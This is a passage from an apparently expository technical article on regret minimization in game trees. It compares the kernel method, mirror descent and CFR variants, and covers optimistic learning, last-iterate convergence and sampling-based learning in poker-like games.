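| Probability of action 1 at A | 4/7 | 9/19 | 27/93 |
| Probability of action 3 at B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 8/9 |

The kernel method saves almost nothing with seven plans, but in the four-round game it cuts the work per round of learning from about 260,000 additions to about 600 operations. It produces the same strategies as multiplicative weights on the full list, so unlike separate learners at the decision points, it needs no extra rounds of learning. It therefore does about 430 times less work in total.

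### The same algorithm as mirror descent

The probabilities after round 1 match those mirror descent produced with the same payoffs. *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for any sequence of payoffs, multiplicative weights on the plans plays the same strategy in every round as mirror descent using dilated entropy with all weights equal to 1. The proof also shows that the kernel computation is another form of mirror descent's standard linear-time update.

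The example suggests the reason. In round 1, the average factor that mirror descent computed was 3/2 at B and 10/3 at D. These are the ratios by which $K_B$ and $K_D$ grew, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 10. To check this in general, write $K_j^t$ for the kernel value computed from $w_t$. The claim is that the value $v_j$ in mirror descent satisfies

$$e^{\eta v_j}=\frac{K_j^{t+1}}{K_j^t}.$$

Suppose both methods play the same strategy in round *t*, and that the claim holds at all decision points below *j*. Mirror descent multiplies the probability of action *a* by $e^{\eta q_j(a)}$, which equals $e^{\eta u_t(ja)}$ times the factors $e^{\eta v_{j'}}$ from the decision points that follow. If we insert the kernel formula for the probability, the old values $K_{j'}^t$ cancel:

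$$b^t_j(a)\,e^{\eta q_j(a)}=\frac{w_t(ja)\prod_{j'}K^t_{j'}}{K^t_j}\cdot e^{\eta u_t(ja)}\prod_{j'}\frac{K^{t+1}_{j'}}{K^t_{j'}}=\frac{w_{t+1}(ja)\prod_{j'}K^{t+1}_{j'}}{K^t_j}.$$

Summing this over the actions gives $K_j^{t+1}/K_j^t$, which proves the claim at *j*. Dividing by that sum gives the kernel formula for round *t* + 1, so the two methods still agree. They also start from the same strategy, because dilated entropy is largest at the uniform mixture over plans.

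Bai and colleagues work with log *K*, the log-partition function, and obtain the strategy as its gradient with respect to the accumulated payoffs. Logarithms are also necessary in practice. In limit hold'em the kernel starts at *N*, which has more than 16 billion digits, whereas log *N* fits in an ordinary floating-point number.

The algorithm was therefore not entirely new in 2022. Fan and colleagues note that programmers had already used dilated entropy with all weights equal to 1, but the known strong-convexity bounds covered only versions with larger weights. Analyzing it as multiplicative weights on a table gave a much better regret bound.

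### What *N* costs in regret

With terminal payoffs between 0 and 1, every plan also earns between 0 and 1 in each round, so the usual analysis for tables applies. Its sharpest standard form gives

$$R_T\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\log N}\qquad\text{for}\qquad\eta=\sqrt{8\log N/T}.$$

In the four-round game, log *N* is 15 log 2, or about 10.4, and the regret is at most 2.3√*T*. Although there are 32,768 plans, the bound is only about four times as large as the bound for a single choice between two actions.

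The next table gives the published bounds that Farina and colleagues compare, without constant factors. As before, *M* is the tree size (16 in the four-round game), *A* is the largest number of actions at a decision point (2), and *D* is the depth of the decision tree (4).

| Method | Order of the regret bound | In the four-round game |
|---|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching | $M\sqrt{A\,T}$ | 22.6√*T* |
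| CFR with multiplicative weights | $M\sqrt{T\log A}$ | 13.3√*T* |
| Mirror descent, 2020 weights | $2^{D/2}M\sqrt{T\log A}$ | 53.3√*T* |
| Mirror descent, dilatable global entropy | $M\sqrt{T\log A}$ | 13.3√*T* |
| Kernel method | $\sqrt{M\,T\log A}$ | 3.3√*T* |
| Kernel method, in terms of *N* | $\sqrt{T\log N}$ | 3.2√*T* |

The number of rounds grows with the square of the bound, so in theory CFR with regret matching needs about 50 times as many rounds as the kernel method.

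Part of this gap comes from the analysis of CFR, not the algorithm itself. As in 52-card Kuhn poker, the published bound counts each choice in a plan as if it came up in every round, although only one of the eight signal histories before the last choice can occur in any play. Let $y_t(j)$ be the probability that the signals in round *t* lead to decision point *j*, assuming the player makes the choices that lead there. Counterfactual values at *j* are proportional to $y_t(j)$, so the local regret is at most $\sqrt{2\sum_t y_t(j)^2}$. For the *n* decision points of one plan at the same depth, these probabilities add up to at most 1 in each round. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their local regrets therefore sum to at most $\sqrt{2nT}$ instead of $n\sqrt{2T}$.

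The four depths, with *n* equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8, add up to 10.2√*T*, compared with 21.2√*T* from the cruder argument. If the signals are fair coin tosses, each depth contributes √(2*T*), for a total of 5.7√*T*. Bai and colleagues also list an earlier result by Zhou and colleagues in which regret grows with the square root of the number of information sets.

| Bound | Rounds that guarantee regret of 0.01 per round |
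|---|---|
| CFR, general bound | 4.5 million |
| CFR, counting each signal history once | 1.05 million |
| CFR, signals from fair coin tosses | 320,000 |
| Kernel method | 52,000 |

The kernel method still has the best guarantee, but by a factor of between 6 and 20 instead of nearly 90.

For limit hold'em, the kernel method's guarantee is no more useful than CFR's. Log *N* is at least 39 billion, so the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 19 billion rounds. CFR+ solved the game in 1,579 rounds.

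### Why no learner can guarantee much less

For an ordinary table with *K* options, it has long been known that no algorithm can remove the log *N* factor (here log *K*) from the bound. An adversary can toss a separate fair coin for each option in every round and set that option's payoff to 1 or −1 accordingly. Past rounds contain no information about future ones, so every learner's average payoff is 0. But some options do better by chance, and after *T* rounds the best of them is ahead by an amount of order √(*T* log *K*).

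This argument does not carry over directly to plans, because plans overlap. In the four-round game, two plans that differ in one last-round choice earn the same payoff after seven of the eight signal histories. There are 32,768 plans but only 128 last-round actions to attach coins to, so the plans' payoffs cannot all be independent. In principle, this could leave the adversary with far fewer than *N* independent options.

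In 2024, Fan and colleagues proved a lower bound based on the number of last choices a plan can specify. In the four-round game that number is 8, so their bound is of order √(*T* · 8 log 2), close to the upper bound of √(*T* · 15 log 2). For some other trees, their bound is too low. For example, a player who can stop or continue at each of 20 decision points in a row, without seeing any signals, has 21 plans. Each plan ends in a single last action, so the 2024 bound contains log 2 where the upper bound contains log 21.

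Soleymani and colleagues later closed the gap for every decision tree by proving that, if *T* is large enough, an adversary can force any learner to have expected regret of at least a constant times √(*T* log *N*).

Their adversary tosses an independent coin for each last action. At every observation point it picks a signal at random, each with probability proportional to the logarithm of the number of plans that remain after it. Every plan and every learner then earns 1 or −1 in each round, with an average of 0. After many rounds, a plan's total divided by √*T* is approximately normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

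The best plan's total follows the structure of the tree. At a decision point, a plan can use whichever action turned out best, so we take a maximum. At an observation point, the plan includes the best continuation for every signal, but a signal with probability *p* occurs in only a fraction *p* of the rounds, so its continuation counts with a factor of √*p*. For the game with seven plans, with an independent standard normal number *G* for each last action, the best total is

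$$\sqrt T\cdot\max\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(\max\{G_3,G_4\}+\max\{G_5,G_6\}\big),\ \max\{G_7,G_8,G_9\}\Big\}.$$

Multiplying this out gives seven normally distributed numbers, one per plan. The plans (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6) share half of their variance, so their correlation is 1/2, while (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 6) are independent.

It remains to show that the maximum is of order √(log *N*). A natural attempt is to work up the tree and show that the best continuation from each point *j* is worth at least $c\sqrt{\log N_j}$, for some constant *c*. This works at observation points. The signal probabilities are $p_j=\log N_j/\log N$, where *N* is now the product of the $N_j$, and therefore

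$$\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}\;c\sqrt{\log N_j}=\frac{c\sum_j\log N_j}{\sqrt{\log N}}=c\sqrt{\log N}.$$

It fails at decision points, where the numbers of plans are added together. The expected maximum of two quantities is at least the larger of their expectations, but the induction needs slightly more, and small shortfalls could accumulate over a deep tree.

Soleymani and colleagues therefore track how different the plans are from each other. For two plans drawn at random, with correlation *ρ*, they study the average of $e^{-\lambda(1-\rho)}$, which is small when few pairs are nearly alike. This average has an exact recursion through maxima and sums, and for *λ* = 2 log *N* it is at most $N^{-1/2}$. The exponential is at least $N^{-1/4}$ for any pair with a correlation of 7/8 or more, so at most a fraction $N^{-1/4}$ of pairs can be that close. A result from graph theory then guarantees a group of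 about $N^{1/4}$ plans in which no two are close. By Sudakov's inequality, a standard result for normal variables, the best plan in this group is ahead by at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log N^{1/4}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\log N}$.

In the four-round game, plans overlap much less than the proof allows for. Any given plan has a correlation of 7/8 or more with only eight others, the ones that change one of its last choices. We can also estimate how far ahead the best plan gets. With one round, the lead is the average of the larger of two independent standard normal numbers, which is 0.56. If we treat the distributions at later steps as normal too, the recursion gives 1.26 for two rounds, 2.17 for three and 3.39 for four. With 32,768 independent options it would be about 4.1, so the overlap takes away less than a fifth of the lead the adversary could otherwise create.

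On a payoff scale from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, this means no learner can guarantee regret below about 1.7√*T* in the long run. Multiplicative weights guarantees at most 2.3√*T*, which leaves little room for improvement.

The general theorem requires *T* to be at least a constant times log¹⁴ *N*, because the proof replaces sums of coin tosses with normal random variables. In the four-round game, log¹⁴ *N* is about 170 trillion, but the 2024 bound holds after only eight rounds of learning. The requirement therefore seems to come from the method of proof more than from the difficulty of learning. A more important limitation is that both results concern a hostile, random environment. When all players are learning, payoffs are more predictable and regret can be much lower.

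### Is it faster than CFR in practice?

Farina and colleagues tested the kernel method against CFR in three- and four-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. They used optimistic multiplicative weights, which takes the latest payoffs as a prediction of the next ones. The prediction changes only the numbers $w(\sigma)$, so the kernel computation stays the same. They compared this method with the original CFR and with a version that resets negative regrets, as CFR+ does. In all four games, the largest regret of any player leveled off under the kernel method but kept growing under both versions of CFR.

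The result depended on the learning rate. The researchers tried 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, and the largest made the players' strategies diverge in three-player Leduc poker. The payoff ranges in these games are between 6 and 28 chips wide, so if payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the equivalent learning rates are 0.6 to 280. (The paper describes the rescaled rates as smaller, but they must be larger to offset the smaller payoffs.) The theorem that predicts constant or nearly constant regret requires much smaller rates, so it does not explain these runs.

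The experiments also measured total regret in games with more than two players. Farina and colleagues did not test the kernel method on two-player zero-sum games, where CFR is known for reducing exploitability quickly.

One likely reason for CFR's advantage is that the kernel method uses a single learning rate for the whole tree. In 52-card Kuhn poker, Player 1 has 3⁵² plans, so log *N* is about 57. For 10,000 rounds, the learning rate from the regret bound is about 0.053 per chip. Suppose one action with a particular card is a chip better than another. Player 1 holds that card only once in 52 hands, so the odds between the two actions change by only about 0.1 percent per round and take almost 1,000 rounds to change by a factor of *e*. Regret matching is unaffected by the scale of the payoffs and can drop the worse action after the first round.

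A larger learning rate speeds up the kernel method, but it has to be tuned for each game. The method has therefore not replaced CFR for zero-sum poker. Its main benefit has been theoretical, because results proved for multiplicative weights on tables now also hold for trees, with *N* as the number of options.

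## Which results for payoff tables reached game trees late, and why?

Before the kernel method, researchers had to prove each new result about learning in payoff tables again for game trees. Farina and colleagues list optimistic learning and last-iterate convergence among the ideas that researchers extended to trees later, sometimes with weaker guarantees. The size of the normal form explains only part of this delay.

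### Optimistic learning

*Optimistic* learners use the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. In multiplicative weights, this means counting the latest payoff twice and removing the extra copy one round later:

$$x_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;x_t(a)\,e^{\eta\,(2u_t(a)-u_{t-1}(a))}.$$

In the regret bound for mirror descent, the cost that grew with *T* came from being one step behind the payoffs. With a forecast, that cost depends only on how wrong the forecast was. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, express this as

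$$R_T\le\frac{\Omega}{\eta}+\eta\sum_t\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|^2-\frac{1}{8\eta}\sum_t\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

The first norm is the largest change in any option's payoff, and the second is the total change in the learner's probabilities.

When both players of a zero-sum game learn this way, Player 1's payoffs change only because Player 2 changes her strategy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$ is at most $\|y_t-y_{t-1}\|$. The middle term in Player 1's bound is therefore at most $\eta\sum_t\|y_t-y_{t-1}\|^2$, and Player 2's bound subtracts $\frac{1}{8\eta}$ times the same sum. With $\eta=1/\sqrt8$ these terms cancel, and so do the ones with the roles reversed. The sum of the two regrets is then at most $2\Omega/\eta$, however long the players continue. Dividing by $T$ gives an error of order $1/T$ for the average strategies, instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

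Suppose each player has 32,768 options, as many as there are plans in the four-round game. The sum of the regrets is then at most 59, which guarantees an error below 0.01 after about 5,900 rounds. The bound for plain multiplicative weights guarantees the same error only after 208,000 rounds. For an error of 0.001, the two figures are 59,000 and 21 million rounds.

Syrgkanis and colleagues credit the first 1/*T* result for learners of this kind to Daskalakis and coauthors, whose method was somewhat unnatural. In 2013, Rakhlin and Sridharan got the same rate by simply counting the last observation twice. In 2015, Syrgkanis and colleagues extended the idea to any number of players and proved that the sum of the players' regrets stays below a constant.

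This argument also works on the strategy polytope, without reference to the *N* plans. But it needs a regularizer with a known strong-convexity constant and a fast update, which *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* describes as the main difficulty. In that paper, from October 2019, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm achieved the full 1/*T* rate on game trees with optimistic learning. Earlier that year, with Brown, they had reached only $T^{-3/4}$ by putting an optimistic learner at every decision point. Payoffs are harder to forecast with that method, because those at one decision point also change whenever the player's own learners further down the tree change their strategies.

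The better rate did not make the new methods faster in general. They converged faster than CFR+ on one small payoff table, where CFR+ converged at only about $T^{-0.74}$, and they also converged quickly on Kuhn poker. On deeper trees, CFR+ still found an equilibrium faster, although the optimistic methods could achieve lower regret.

### Convergence of the strategies being played

All these guarantees concern average strategies. *Last-iterate convergence* means that the current strategies also approach an equilibrium. This matters in large games because storing an average takes extra memory, and averaging neural networks is usually impossible. Brown and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to approximate the average strategy in their 2019 program Deep CFR.

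Plain multiplicative weights fails this test even in *matching pennies*. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a chip if the choices match and loses one if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Suppose Player 1 starts with a 3/4 probability of choosing heads and Player 2 with 1/2, and both use a learning rate of 1/2. The table shows their probabilities of choosing heads.

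| Round | Plain, Player 1 | Plain, Player 2 | Optimistic, Player 1 | Optimistic, Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Under the plain rule, Player 2 moves toward tails to avoid a match, Player 1 follows her, and she moves back toward heads. By round 18 they have completed a loop and are further from equilibrium than when they started, because each player responds to the opponent's strategy from the previous round. A smaller learning rate slows this drift but does not stop it. The averages over the first 17 rounds are much closer to equilibrium, at 0.50 and 0.58. With the forecast, the players spiral in toward equilibrium.

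Syrgkanis and colleagues had seen this stabilizing effect in simulations and asked whether it always happens. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in every zero-sum table with a unique equilibrium, if the learning rate is small enough. In their proof, the strategies first get steadily closer to the equilibrium in relative entropy. Once they are near it, the update acts as a contraction, so they converge to it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not specify how small the learning rate must be.

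Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) added a rate in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, showing that the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks exponentially, which researchers call *linear* convergence. Their theorem for optimistic gradient steps with Euclidean distance did not assume a unique equilibrium and covered bilinear games over any polytope, so it applied to game trees from the start. However, each round is slow because the Euclidean projection takes time of order $P^2\log P$ for *P* sequences.

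A year later, Lee, Kroer and Luo proved in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) last-iterate convergence for optimistic methods with dilated regularizers, which avoid this projection. With dilated entropy, convergence is exponentially fast if the equilibrium is unique. They also showed that the last strategy of CFR can fail to converge, with either regret matching or the version used in CFR+. In limit hold'em, however, Bowling and colleagues had found that the last strategy of CFR+ was better than its average.

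Lee and colleagues' guarantee of exponential convergence requires a learning rate of at most 1/(8n), where n is the number of sequences. Farina and colleagues call this limit impractically small. In the four-round game it is about 1/1,370. The kernel method allows a learning rate of 1/8 because the theorem for payoff tables also applies to it.

The uniqueness assumption is a more serious limitation in trees than in tables. Daskalakis and Panageas note that a table with independently drawn random payoffs has a unique equilibrium with probability 1. The entries of a table built from a tree depend on one another, so this result does not apply. Different mixtures over plans can also have the same sequence form, so the table of plans can have many equilibria even if there is only one in sequence form. Kuhn poker has many equilibria in both forms, since Player 1 can choose *α* freely.

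In 2021, Hsieh and colleagues removed the uniqueness assumption for learning rates that follow a suitable schedule. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, removed it for a small constant learning rate, with help from ChatGPT on the main new step of the proof. The kernel method extends this result directly to game trees, including Kuhn poker. The proof shows convergence but gives no rate. Wei and colleagues have conjectured that the exponential rate also holds without uniqueness.

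### Low regret with many players

In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' regrets is never negative. With a learning rate slightly below $1/\sqrt8$, this limits the total movement of both players' strategies, so each player's own regret also stays below a constant. In other games the sum can be very negative, and one player's regret could keep growing while another's falls.

Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore proved a weaker bound for individual players. Optimistic learners change their strategies by an amount of order *η* per round, so everyone's payoffs also change by order *η*. The regret bound then has terms of order 1/*η* and $\eta^3T$. Choosing $\eta=T^{-1/4}$ makes both of order $T^{1/4}$, so play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-3/4}$.

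Chen and Peng improved the regret to $T^{1/6}$ in 2020, but only for two players. In 2021, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved a bound of order $\log^4T$ for any number of players using optimistic multiplicative weights. As Farina and colleagues state it, a game with *n* players needs a learning rate of at most $1/(Cn\log^4T)$, and each player's regret is then at most

$$\frac{\log K}{\eta}+C'\log T,$$

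where *K* is the player's number of options and *C* and *C′* are constants.

In principle this theorem already covered trees, with *K* equal to *N*, but the learners that could run on trees had regret of order $T^{1/4}$. In 2022 the kernel method achieved the theorem's bound on trees, with log *N* in place of log *K*, and this required no new proof about regret.

The improvement is mainly theoretical. If we ignore constants, $\log^4 T$ is smaller than $T^{1/4}$ only after about $10^{29}$ rounds, and smaller than $\sqrt{T}$ only after about 200 billion. Fan and colleagues proved a more useful rate for trees in 2024. Their *clairvoyant* mirror descent approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of order $n\log N\log T/T$. After a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14, while $\log^4 T$ is about 36,000.

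In 2025, Soleymani and coauthors introduced *cautious optimism*, a general procedure for speeding up existing learning methods. They report that it achieves a rate of 1/*T* in general convex games. This class includes game trees, so the result covered them from the start.

### What caused the delays?

The table uses the year in which each result first appeared.

| Result | Payoff tables | Game trees | Main obstacle in trees |
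|---|---|---|---|
| Error of order 1/*T* with optimistic learning (two-player zero-sum) | 2013 | 2019 | regularizer with known constants |
| Regret of order $T^{1/4}$ for each of many players | 2015 | 2019 | same |
| Last-iterate convergence, no rate | 2018 | 2020 | proof for general polytopes |
| Last-iterate convergence at an exponential rate | 2020 | 2020; with linear-time updates, 2021 | cost of the projection |
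| Regret of order $\log^4T$ for each of many players | 2021 | 2022 | size of the normal form |
| Error of order 1/*T* with many players | 2025 | 2025 | none |

The size of the normal form directly delayed only the $\log^4T$ bound, and that delay was the shortest. Optimistic learning and last-iterate convergence were extended to game trees through methods that work on sequences, where the geometry of the strategy polytope caused the difficulty.

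Geometry doesn't fully explain the six-year delay for optimistic learning. Explicit constants for dilated entropy had been available since 2015, the year Syrgkanis and colleagues published their paper on optimistic learning, but the first paper to combine the two appeared only in 2019. The success of CFR in poker is a likely reason. CFR+ was part of all three breakthroughs in two-player poker between 2015 and 2017, and its error often fell like 1/*T* in practice, although no theorem guaranteed that rate. Anyone who wanted a proven 1/*T* rate could already use the excessive gap technique, which Hoda and colleagues had adapted to game trees by 2010. Optimistic learning therefore promised little immediate benefit to people trying to solve poker.

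The size of the normal form also delayed results indirectly, because researchers believed it made the normal form unusable. If somebody had extended Takimoto and Warmuth's 2003 method from paths to plans then, every later theorem about optimistic multiplicative weights would have applied to trees as soon as it appeared. In that sense, the belief contributed to most of the delays listed in the table, even where the size itself was not the obstacle.

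### Constant regret for CFR

The kernel method does not help with regret matching, the rule behind the fastest poker programs. Zhang and colleagues proved the first constant-regret result for CFR with this kind of rule in October 2025. The same paper contains the first such result for payoff tables, so the result did not reach game trees later. The main difficulty was in regret matching itself, since the predictive version used in predictive CFR+ converges at only about 1/√*T* on one three-by-three table.

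Zhang and colleagues trace this to the length of the vector of stored regrets, which acts like the inverse of a learning rate. When the vector is long, a new payoff hardly changes the strategy. In predictive regret matching the vector can shrink, which makes the player's strategy change abruptly and the opponent's forecasts inaccurate. The new rule shifts the predicted regrets so that the vector doesn't shrink. It also takes a trial step before each real one, as mirror prox does. Like plain regret matching, it needs no learning rate and is unaffected by the scale of the payoffs.

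The theorem for trees requires an equilibrium in which each player's own moves lead to each of their decision points with positive probability. Kuhn poker has such an equilibrium because Player 2 acts only once and, when *α* is below 1/3, Player 1 checks each card with positive probability. A game fails the condition if, for example, an opening action that leads to further decisions is always worse than another.

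The proof sums the local regrets, weighting each by the probability that the player's own equilibrium moves lead to that decision point. In a zero-sum game, this sum over both players cannot be negative. But each local bound subtracts a term for the learner's own movement, as in the optimistic regret bound, so the total movement must stay finite. This keeps the forecast errors and the regrets below a constant. A decision point with weight zero drops out of the sum, so the argument does not limit how much its learner moves.

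Under this condition, the average strategies have an error of order 1/*T*, and in at least one of the first *T* rounds the current strategies have an error of order 1/√*T*. The constants depend on the game and get worse as the smallest weight approaches zero, so the theorem may give only a weak guarantee for a large poker game. In experiments on small games, the last strategies produced by the new rule appeared to converge exponentially fast, which no current theorem explains.

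### Learning from outcomes alone

All the results so far assume that players learn what each of their options would have earned. With *bandit feedback*, they see only their own actions and the resulting payoffs. Average strategies can then reach an error of order $t^{-1/2}$ after *t* rounds. For last-iterate convergence, Fiegel and coauthors proved in 2025 that the current strategies cannot be guaranteed to do better than $t^{-1/4}$ if the players don't communicate. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many at the $t^{-1/2}$ rate.

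In April 2026, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues matched this limit up to logarithmic factors in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. Earlier methods had guaranteed rates of $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability, or $t^{-1/6}$ on average. A player with bandit feedback estimates the payoff of an action $a$ by dividing what she received by the probability $x(a)$ of choosing it, so rare actions produce very large estimates. The new method uses the regularizer $-\sum_a\log x(a)$, which makes steps smaller for rare actions and keeps these estimates from destabilizing the strategy. A second penalty, which weakens over time, pulls the players toward strategies that give every action some probability and stops them from cycling.

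The same paper extends the method to trees with perfect recall, using almost the same proof and one logarithm per sequence. The error bound has the same rate and grows with the total number of sequences, not the number of plans. Each update changes the strategy throughout the tree, even though the player has seen only one path. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether a player could update only the decision points on that path.

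## What can be done when even one pass over the tree is too slow?

The methods so far compute exact payoffs, which generally means reading every terminal node in every round. Two-player no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶⁵ nodes, according to Farina's lecture notes. No computer could finish even one pass over a tree that large, so a program has to learn from a small part of the tree or from a smaller game.

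### Sampling the tree

Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009), showed how CFR can learn from a random sample of terminal nodes. A counterfactual value is a sum with one term $c(z)$ for each terminal node *z* below the action. Sampled CFR adds up only the terms in the sample and divides each by the probability $s(z)$ that the sample includes it:

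$$\hat q_j(a)=\sum_{z\text{ in the sample}}\frac{c(z)}{s(z)} .$$

A node that appears in one sample out of ten therefore counts ten times when it appears. On average it contributes $s(z)\cdot c(z)/s(z)=c(z)$, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its expected value is the exact counterfactual value. This holds only if every relevant node has some chance of appearing.

*Outcome sampling* plays out a single hand and updates only the decision points along it. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker choose every action with probability 1/2. The exact value of betting with a Jack is −1/6, as in the first round of CFR worked out earlier. When Player 1 bets with a Jack in a sampled hand, weighting turns a payoff of 1 into an estimate of 2, and a payoff of −2 into −4. In all other hands the estimate is 0. The estimates average to −1/6, but their standard deviation is 1.28, almost eight times the size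 of the exact value. It takes about 16,000 hands to reduce the typical error of the average to 0.01.

The factor of 2 comes from Player 1's own probability of betting. The probabilities of chance events and Player 2's actions appear in both $c(z)$ and $s(z)$, so they cancel. In a longer game, the player's own probabilities multiply, so after 20 choices with probability 1/2 each, the weight at the last decision point is about a million.

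*External sampling* avoids these weights. When it updates Player 1, it draws the cards and Player 2's actions at random but tries all of Player 1's actions. In Kuhn poker, it visits two or three terminal nodes instead of 30. The estimated value of betting with a Jack still averages −1/6, but the individual estimates are now 1, −2 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.90. In the four-round game with two actions and two signals, external sampling visits 16 of the 256 terminal nodes. In any game where both sides make about equally many choices, it visits roughly the square root of the number of nodes.

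### How many more rounds does sampling need?

Lanctot and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − *p*, the regret bound for external sampling is larger than the bound for exact CFR by a factor of

$$1+\sqrt{2/p} .$$

For 95 percent confidence this factor is 7.3, which means about 54 times as many rounds of learning. In the four-round game, that increase outweighs the 16-fold saving per round. With ten rounds of play, external sampling visits 1,024 terminal nodes per round of learning instead of about a million, and it needs 19 times less work in total to reach the same guarantee.

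For outcome sampling, the bound contains another factor of 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the smallest probability of sampling any relevant terminal node. If all moves in the four-round game are equally likely, *δ* is 1/256, and the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows by a further factor of 65,536.

Farina gives a bound that depends less on the confidence level. With probability at least 1 − *p*, sampling changes the regret by at most

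$$(W+\hat W)\sqrt{2T\log(1/p)},$$

where *W* and $\hat W$ are the most that switching strategies can change a round's payoff, under the exact payoffs and under the estimates. Large weights increase $\hat W$, and the number of rounds needed grows with its square.

Sampling performed better in the 2009 paper's experiments than these bounds suggest. The experiments covered a 500-card version of Kuhn poker, the bidding game Goofspiel, tic-tac-toe with delayed information about the opponent's moves, and a pursuit game.

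| Game | Nodes in the tree | Exact CFR, per round | External sampling, per round | Outcome sampling, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-card poker | 22.4 million | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel | 98.3 million | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe | 70.4 million | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Pursuit game | 91.8 million | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

In Goofspiel, both sampling methods reached an exploitability below 0.5 after visiting a few million nodes, while exact CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat exact CFR on all four games, though only narrowly on tic-tac-toe, where outcome sampling did worse than exact CFR. Tic-tac-toe has many bad moves, and exact CFR can skip the parts of the tree that follow them. The first round of exact CFR visited 142 million nodes, but some later rounds visited only 5 million.

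### Learning only from the games played

Outcome sampling also works for a player who does not know the opponent's strategy. If the sample comes from the opponent's actual moves, her probabilities cancel and the player needs only his own probabilities and the payoff, so the method suits bandit feedback.

The number of strategies matters much more in this setting. A learner who sees the payoffs of all *K* options in a table needs on the order of $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring regret per round below *ε*. If she sees only the payoff of the option she chose, she needs on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, because she has to try the options separately. The logarithm kept the number of rounds manageable even for an exponentially large table. Without it, a learner who treats plans as unrelated options would need exponentially many games.

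The tree removes this problem because plans share their parts. One hand provides information about every plan that would have made the same moves in it. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, proved that two players can find an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game after a number of games of order

$$\frac{H^3\,(XA+YB)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

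up to logarithmic factors. The players have *X* and *Y* decision points, with *A* and *B* actions at each, and *H* is the length of the game. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$, so only the dependence on *H* and the logarithms remain open. Soleymani and colleagues credit both this work and *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (2022), by Fiegel and coauthors, with matching upper and lower bounds for this setting.

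The lower bound is easy to see for a player who observes one of *X* equally likely signals and then picks one of *A* actions. For each signal, she has to try every action about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times to find one that is better by *ε*, because what she learns under one signal doesn't help her with the others. Each signal comes up on average once in *X* games, so she needs about $XA/\varepsilon^2$ games in total.

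For this player, log *N* equals *X* log *A*, so full information would reduce the number of games only by a factor of about *A*/log *A*. The gap is wider in deeper trees because log *N* reflects only the choices in a single plan, while a player with bandit feedback must also explore the decision points that a good plan rules out.

| Four-round game | Quantity that multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Value |
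|---|---|---|
| Full information | $\log N$ | 10.4 |
| Bandit feedback, using the tree | $XA$ | 170 |
| Bandit feedback, plans as separate options | $N$ | 32,768 |

Earlier methods had guarantees that grew at least as fast as $X^2A$, which is 14,450 here. Bai and colleagues removed one factor of *X* by balancing exploration. For each depth of the tree, they define a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to the number of the player's decision points it leads to at that depth. In the game with seven plans, action 1 leads to two further decision points and action 2 to one, so this policy plays action 1 with probability 2/3. If Player 2's move is a fair coin toss, each of the three later decision points then comes up in a third of games.

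They built these policies into mirror descent and CFR. The mirror-descent version uses them to weight its penalty and updates only the decision points reached in the latest game. The CFR version uses them to play extra exploratory games, which raises the total number of games by a factor of about *H*. With more than two players, the number of rounds needed for coarse correlated equilibrium depends on the largest *XA* among the players, not on the product over all players.

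Both versions require the number of decision points that follow each action. The paper calls this a mild requirement because one traversal of the tree provides the numbers, but in a very large game even one traversal is infeasible. Some earlier methods don't need these numbers, but they have weaker guarantees.

Even linear dependence on *X* is too much for real poker. Limit hold'em has about 1.4 × 10¹³ merged decision points with at least two actions each. For an error of 0.01 on a payoff scale of 1, and ignoring constant factors, the lower bound for the hardest games of that size is almost 3 × 10¹⁷ hands, which would take about nine years at a billion hands per second.

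### Growing a table one strategy at a time

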